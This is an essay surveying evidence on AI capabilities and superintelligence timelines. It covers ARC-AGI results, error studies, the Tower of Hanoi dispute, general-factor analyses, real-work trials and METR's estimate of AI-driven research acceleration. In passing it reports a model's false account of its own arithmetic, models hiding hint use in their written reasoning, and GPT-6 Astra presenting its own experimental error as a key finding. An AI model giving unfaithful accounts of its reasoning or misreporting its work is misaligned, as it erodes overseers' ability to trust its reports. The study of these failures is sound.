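*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His article *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

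The setup is the software that connects a model to the game. It can determine how the model receives the grid, how many earlier moves stay in the context window, and whether the model can keep notes. If the software drops old moves to save space, the model may have to press a button again to relearn what it does, which lowers its score even if its reasoning is excellent. A low score may thus come partly from poor software. An adapted setup removes such obstacles, but it may also contain an engineer's insight into how to play, in which case the engineer deserves some of the credit.

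The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and Claude did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The adapted result is also relevant to what AI can do in practice, because companies routinely adapt software to their models. In eight months, AI went from almost complete failure to solving most of the games, whichever result is used.

Something similar happened with the previous version of the test, which used still puzzles instead of games. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Developers may have trained later models on similar puzzles, so some of the improvement could come from practice rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar problems. But even after practice, a model, like a person, still has to solve each new puzzle.

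### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question.

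A few percentage points of accuracy can matter a great deal in a long task. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will complete 5 steps in a row without an error 86% of the time, but 50 steps only 22% of the time. The task can still succeed if the system notices its mistakes and corrects them.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with questions about text, probably because written steps can't recover a detail, such as the position of a clock's hands, that the model missed when it processed the image.

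Kelly and colleagues started from known mistakes, so the 73% describes errors on their exam, and the figure may be quite different in ordinary use. The exam still reveals a weakness that a mathematics test would miss. People who can prove a new theorem can almost always read a clock, but an AI's ability to prove one is not good evidence that it can read a clock.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

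In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

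To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

Researchers found that reasoning models did well on puzzles of moderate size, but that above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote fewer reasoning steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

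Critics replied that the test had mistaken limits on how much a model can write for failures of reasoning. The researcher Alex Lawsen made this argument in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude. The models had to list every move. If a move takes about 10 tokens, a full answer for 15 disks takes about 328,000, and one of the models could write at most 64,000, so it could not have given the right answer however well it understood the puzzle. Some models wrote that they were stopping because the list would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly. He also pointed out that some of the test's larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the test had wrongly counted models as failing when they didn't solve them.

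The output limit doesn't explain everything. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at around ten disks. Small slips are a plausible reason. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks almost never. Apple found a weakness in carrying out long procedures without help, but a person asked to write out a thousand moves by hand would probably slip too. The claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning went well beyond that evidence.

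The Riemann proof shows how much feedback matters. It has about 500 times as many lines as the 15-disk puzzle has moves, and Lean would have rejected it for a single invalid step. But Lean also reports where a proof goes wrong, so the author can fix the mistake before building on it. The Apple test gave models no such feedback, so they had to be much more accurate at each step to succeed.

### Whether models reason as people do

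A right answer is poor evidence of how a model reached it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of Raven's matrices, grids of shapes in which the test-taker has to spot the pattern and supply the missing piece. When researchers turned the shapes into digits so that language models could read them, the models did about as well as people, but they may have used a different method. To find out, Shah and colleagues recommend comparing which problems are hard for people and for models, comparing the mistakes they make, and changing parts of the model to see which ones matter.

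By that standard, the misread pictures are evidence of a difference, and so are some findings from tracing the steps inside models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another determined that the last digit was 5, since 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

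Some of the model's other steps were ones a person might well take, though probably through very different mechanisms. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented Texas internally and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered Sacramento.

The model's false account of its addition raises doubt about the written steps of reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Shah and colleagues warn that a model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people do this too.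 Models solve much harder problems when they write out their steps, so the steps do contribute to the answer, but they may leave out something important.

### Whether superintelligence needs human reasoning

Under Bostrom's definition it doesn't, because proving a theorem counts as success whatever method produced the proof. Reasoning is also the clearest counterexample to the mapping argument's first premise. Neuroscientists still can't explain how a mathematician's brain finds a proof, but by rewarding right answers, engineers have built systems that find proofs. It is getting harder to defend the premise by calling mathematics another special case, like chess, because the list of special cases keeps growing and the ARC games, at least, were meant to be unlike anything the models had practised.

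Superintelligence needs reasoning that works where nobody can check the answer quickly. A government that chooses an economic policy can't see what another policy would have done, and it may argue for decades about what caused the result. Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening matters a lot here, because most of the available data come from observation rather than experiments. Theorems and grid games don't test this kind of reasoning well. People are often bad at it too, so the standard to beat is lower than in mathematics, but it is much harder to tell when a machine has beaten it.

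Reasoning as humans do could still be an advantage when someone has to follow an argument before acting on it, as a patient does before agreeing to an operation. A system could instead reason in its own way and then translate the result, provided the translation was accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a clear account of how it added 36 and 59, but the account did not match how it had actually added them.

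## Does superiority at some tasks imply superiority at all?

AI has produced famous proofs but has also misread pictures. This uneven record at reasoning fits the narrowness argument, the claim that beating people at analytical tasks does not show that AI is close to beating them at everything. The strength of the argument depends on whether progress in one ability brings progress in the others.

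### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained that AI researchers treated every improvement in their programs, however small, as progress along a path to real intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

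Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, where she argues that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum. She gives three examples of supposed first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. These examples look less alike now than they did in 2021. Deep Blue's method of searching through chess moves contributed little to today's language models, whereas GPT-3 was an early version of them, and its successors prove theorems. People can commit the first-step fallacy, but some supposed first steps are real, depending on whether the method still works when engineers apply it to harder and more varied problems.

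*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, makes Mitchell's point more cautiously, saying that advances in a narrow kind of intelligence may not apply to everyday human intelligence. That is easy to accept, but it leaves open which advances do apply.

Language models have done better at common sense than Dreyfus or Mitchell expected. Both thought it would be the obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4 full marks for common-sense knowledge, which they test with questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Answering such questions is easier than acting sensibly in a kitchen, but programs before language models could rarely answer them.

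Kevin Kelly goes further than Mitchell, arguing in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. He also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

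Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than another, we can call her better without a single scale of athletic ability. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works the same way, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains. The point about trade-offs has a similar weakness, because a superintelligence only has to outperform people, and it could do that while losing at chess to a specialised chess program.

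### A single scale for every mind

Kelly objects to the picture of intelligence as one line, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses further up and AI eventually beyond them. The Legg-Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, is a mathematical version of such a scale. Their idea, as Gilestro words it in *The Mimicry Trap*, is that intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

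Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. The agent acts in it and receives observations and rewards.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could run the environment. It measures how complex the environment is.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
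- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could run.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 10, 12 and 20 bits. If the simplest has a weight of 1, the next has a weight of 1/4 and the most complex about 1/1,000. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others scores 0.9. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simplest and a perfect 1 in both the others scores only about 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.001), so it counts as less intelligent than the agent that fails at two of the three tasks.

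So an agent that scores higher on a single scale isn't necessarily better at everything. The weights also make the formula a poor guide to the tasks that matter most to people. Any program that simulated a realistic negotiation would be enormously long, so that negotiation would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter showed that it's possible to define intelligence as one number, but we need evidence from real systems to know whether different abilities rise together in them.

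### The verdict depends on how the scores are combined

Suppose we test ten abilities, and people score 100 on each. An AI system scores 500 on three of them and 20 on the other seven.

| Way of combining the ten scores | Result (people = 100) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add them up and divide by ten | 164 |
| Geometric mean: multiply them together and take the tenth root | about 53 |
| Harmonic mean: divide ten by the sum of 1/score | about 28 |
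| Minimum: take the lowest | 20 |

Depending on how its scores are combined, the same system is 64% better than people, about half as good, or a fifth as good. Doubling its three high scores to 1,000 would raise the arithmetic mean to 314 but leave the minimum at 20.

The right choice depends on how someone will use the system. A company that can limit the system to work it is good at will get scores of 500 and may not care about the rest. But a surgeon with superb knowledge and shaky hands is limited by her hands. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is close to using the minimum score, though it allows a few exceptions. By that definition, a system that beats people at three abilities in ten is not a superintelligence, and further progress in those three wouldn't make it one.

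### The ability profile of GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues use an arithmetic mean. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and each is worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
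| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, which suggests that many abilities improve together, but three didn't change. Both models lost points on memory retrieval because they often stated false things as fact. Both were slow at tasks with images and sound, or couldn't do them.

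These scores are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a profile of a newer model. The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the original figures. Today's models would almost certainly score higher for reasoning, given their results on new mathematics and unfamiliar games. Their scores for storing memories are harder to guess.

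In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gets nine points towards general intelligence for its speed, though it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

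*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the totals using averages that low scores pull down more. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, one point above the published total, but its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is zero. Fourati prefers a score that averages over the whole range from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

His figures are low partly because of how he handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero for storing memories with a floor of one in a million. A floor of 1% would have raised the geometric mean from 16% to about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but percentages on such different scales could easily be close by chance.

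The stricter averages do show how progress might look if one weakness holds a system back. Suppose a new model scored 30% for storing memories and otherwise matched GPT-5's scores. Fourati's arithmetic mean would rise by three points, from 58% to 61%, but his geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. Someone who judges AI by its weakest ability may therefore see little progress for years, followed by a sudden large gain.

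### Whether AI abilities rise together

For most of AI's history, superiority at some tasks did not imply superiority at all tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaGo became the best in the world at their games without getting better at anything else. An engineer who made Deep Blue twice as good at chess would have learned nothing about when a machine could write a good letter.

Language models are different because the same training improves many abilities. For example, nobody builds them to play a particular game, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

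Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Statisticians estimate such a factor by finding the weighted total of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

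Researchers have since treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks (the standard tests of AI) as the mental tests. Ilić and Gignac did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives their factor's share as 65.6%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger factor, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker one.

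| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Differences explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | not stated | 39 in the full index | about 50% |

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting language. But even tests of quite different abilities tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

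Part of this agreement arises because a model from 2025 is better than one from 2022 at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Epoch AI itself warns that comparing models released years apart makes the correlations higher.

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated without being at the same level. Suppose each new model scores 100 points more than the last in mathematics and 2 points more in reading pictures. The correlation is 1, but the models could be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at reading pictures. A general factor in AI also compares models only with one another. Some models can prove new theorems but can't read a clock, while people who can read a clock usually can't prove new theorems, so no single ranking fits both models and people.

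The general factor does count against the stronger version of the narrowness argument, which holds that success at analytical tasks is no evidence of general ability. That was true of Deep Blue, but language models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at other things, so a good mathematics score is some evidence about a model's other abilities. The evidence is weakest for abilities that benchmarks rarely test, such as running a team for a year.

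### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

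After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern in the scores: some models were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the pattern said, "it's Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this apparently hadn't improved the models' mathematics to the same degree. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they might not need that data if one ability governed everything.

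Krakauer's analysis also suggests that a model's score on one kind of task now predicts less about its scores on others. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Mathematics scores seem to have split from scores on tests of broad recall, which would make sense, since reasoning training rewards answers a program can check. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm the split. The difference between the leading companies' models is still small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

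A contingent world would give more support to those who expect a long wait, because every ability would need its own data and investment, and progress would slow if the money ran out. But it wouldn't show that any particular ability is out of reach. If developers have succeeded at nearly everything they have paid to improve, that is a reason to expect more successes, at least where they can collect good data and grade the results.

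### Tests on real work

Mitchell warns that a benchmark's name can suggest a broader ability than the benchmark measures. By 2021, machines had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", but some had done so by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Paid work is a better test of general ability because it usually requires several abilities at once, and weakness in any one of them can make the result unacceptable to the client.

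The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Among the failures, about 46% involved work below a professional standard and 36% involved incomplete or unusable files. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

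This is a large improvement in 13 months, and it extends beyond analytical tasks, since much freelance work has no single right answer. But Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects. An agent also passes by matching one competent freelancer, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart describe an October 2026 round with six models and 11 tasks. Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

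In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but didn't allow them enough tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who made the same mistake would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

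The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

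Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart in the trial on Epoch AI's own work. This is good evidence for the narrowness argument, because the index did not show a difference that an employer would notice. The trial's finding of complete failure is less informative than it sounds, because if researchers drop each task that AI masters, only tasks that it fails will remain. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and staff now partly automate that step.

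Low scores can also come from a deliberate choice of hard tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, and the best model scored 12%. The test was built to track the most advanced models, which an easy test couldn't do. The result shows that AI has plenty of room to improve at expert work, but it can't show how far AI is behind human experts without their scores on the same tasks.

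### LeCun's objection from the physical world

All these tests take place on a computer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they leave out the most important part of intelligence. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he founded AMI to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that language models are useful and handle symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence.

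LeCun argues that a four-year-old learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has received about 115 terabytes, hardly any of it in words. That is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text.

The amount of data alone doesn't prove much. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas text is dense with information. Children who are blind from birth also receive far less data but grow up with common sense. They still touch things, move around and find out what happens, so LeCun could reply that interaction matters more than sight.

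The tasks that are hard for robots provide better evidence for his view. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec argued that evolution had refined those skills over an immense time, so people use them without noticing how complicated they are. Reasoning, he thought, is much newer and feels hard only because people are not very good at it.

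Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Mitchell recalls forecasts of ten million of them by 2020, none of which came true. Waymo's driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the forecasts were wrong about the date, but the skill was achievable. The system that drives the car still can't do other tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. Household robots are further behind. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but it sometimes failed and was less reliable than a ten-year-old would have been.

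LeCun sets robots a similar test. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that robots will need to perform actions they haven't been trained to do, by predicting what comes next as people do. He also said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because both fields once seemed to demand the most original thought, and engineers would build better AI by writing software.

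Whether LeCun's objection affects the date of superintelligence depends on whether "virtually all domains" includes physical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their definition of AGI because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the psychological list they started from has 16 broad abilities, six of them physical or sensory. If a superintelligence has to cook, nurse and repair roofs better than people, it can't arrive before good robots do. If it only has to think better, it can hire people for manual work, as architects do. It would still need to understand materials and movement well enough to give sensible instructions, and models are weaker at that than at mathematics.

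### Whether critics keep moving the standard

People impressed by AI often complain that sceptics change the test as soon as a machine passes it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, sees the same habit in the study of animals. When New Caledonian crows made hooked tools, sceptics called it instinct and found new explanations for each later feat until the evidence became overwhelming.

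Gilestro asks sceptics to name the evidence that would change their minds, and sets three conditions. Someone must be able to run the test, the same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must choose the test before seeing the result. "Real understanding" fails the first condition unless the sceptic explains how to measure it.

Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess, and when Deep Blue showed that they were wrong, it made sense for them to stop using chess as a test. But a sceptic who changes the standard after every success has stopped learning from the evidence. Each abandoned test should make her less confident that the next one requires general intelligence or that a machine will take long to pass it.

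Enthusiasts can change the standard for AGI too. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses the AI critic Gary Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then demanding abilities closer to superintelligence. It declares that AGI is already here under Forrester's own definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which a narrow product could do.

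The narrowness argument works with a fixed standard. Bostrom published his definition in 2014, and today's systems don't meet it. The Remote Labor Index satisfies Gilestro's conditions fairly well, since human professionals had already done its projects. A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI would need to match professionals on half of those projects would now be close to having to change her mind.

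### Narrow systems working together

Kelly expects AI to develop as machinery has. After 200 years of industry, machines taken together can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything.

The analogy works less well for software. An engineer who tried to combine a crane with a sewing machine would get something bad at both jobs. But programs can share a computer without interfering with each other, and an AI agent that is mediocre at chess can run a chess program. The person who gives the agent a task may see a single system with the abilities of both the agent and the chess program.

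In the ten-ability example, suppose the system that scores 500 on three abilities works with two others, one that scores 500 on another three and one that scores 500 on the remaining four. If each task goes to whichever system is best at it, the lowest score rises from 20 to 500, although none of the three systems has improved. Human organisations rely on the same effect when a company of specialists builds an airliner that none of them would know how to build alone.

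Such a team would still need a coordinator to recognise the kind of problem, choose the right specialist and notice when the answer is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's blank runs and the models' preference for their own work suggest that current systems are weak at noticing wrong answers. Many tasks also can't be divided neatly. Within a few seconds, a negotiator reads the other side's faces, remembers what they said last week and recalculates the price, and each of these affects the others.

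Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such combinations. They call it a "contortion" when developers use a long context window to make up for a model's inability to store memories, or a search engine to make up for its false statements, because the system can look more general than it is. A critic who cares about performance shouldn't object to a substitute that works as well as the ability it replaces. But a combination can't supply an ability that none of its parts has, and no AI system yet learns a job over months as a good employee does.

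## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

Few people are certain that the mapping argument is right or certain that it is wrong, so a careful forecast should allow for both. Suppose superintelligence by 2035 has a 5% chance if scientists must map the brain first and a 60% chance if they don't need to. If m is the probability that mapping is necessary, the overall chance is:

P(superintelligence by 2035) = m × 5% + (1 − m) × 60%

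Someone who is 80% sure that mapping is necessary gets 16% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%), while someone who is 20% sure gets 49%. The 5% and 60% are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

The first person gets 12 of her 16 points from the possibility that she is wrong about mapping, so the speed of AI progress without help from brain science matters even to her answer. It matters more to the second person's answer, which would fall from 49% to 25% if she cut the 60% to 30%. Most published forecasts assume that nobody has to map the brain, so they are in effect estimates of the chance set here at 60%.

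### AI that does AI research

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon mostly rely on AI taking over AI research, with each better AI speeding up the work on the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). Several new companies, including Mirendil, now work on self-improving AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

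Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divide the route into milestones:

1. **Automated Coder.** A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
2. **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather keep the AI than the best human researchers working without AI.
3. **Top-expert-dominating AI.** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

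The last milestone is similar to Bostrom's superintelligence but easier to reach, since the AI only has to match the experts and doesn't have to do physical work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents and automated tests can carry out the process together, without a program that rewrites its own code, as long as each round of improvements helps to produce the next. The paper adds that AI doing a growing share of research doesn't prove that this is happening. If AI wrote all of a company's code but coding had never held up its research, its models would improve no faster than before.

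Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its models' ability, by some measure. Each doubling makes research s times faster, but the next doubling takes d times as much work because researchers have used up the easy ideas. Each doubling then takes d ÷ s times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if s is greater than d and slows down if s is less than d.

- With s = 2 and d = 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. On paper, infinitely many of them fit into four years. In practice, a shortage of chips or something else would stop the process first.
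- With s = 1.5 and d = 2, they take 12 months, 16 months, 21 months and so on. Progress slows down even though AI is contributing more and more.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had very little data from inside an AI company to test this prediction.

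### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the review and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November.

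METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

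Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

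METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit AI training best. The acceleration itself is fairly well supported, but the 80% figure is much less certain. That figure matters more for an intelligence explosion, because a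 speed-up from other causes wouldn't feed back into itself.

### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's findings to revise the AI Futures Project's dates. It estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, roughly the old rate of 1 plus 80% of METR's extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

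All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
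| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | median February 2027 |

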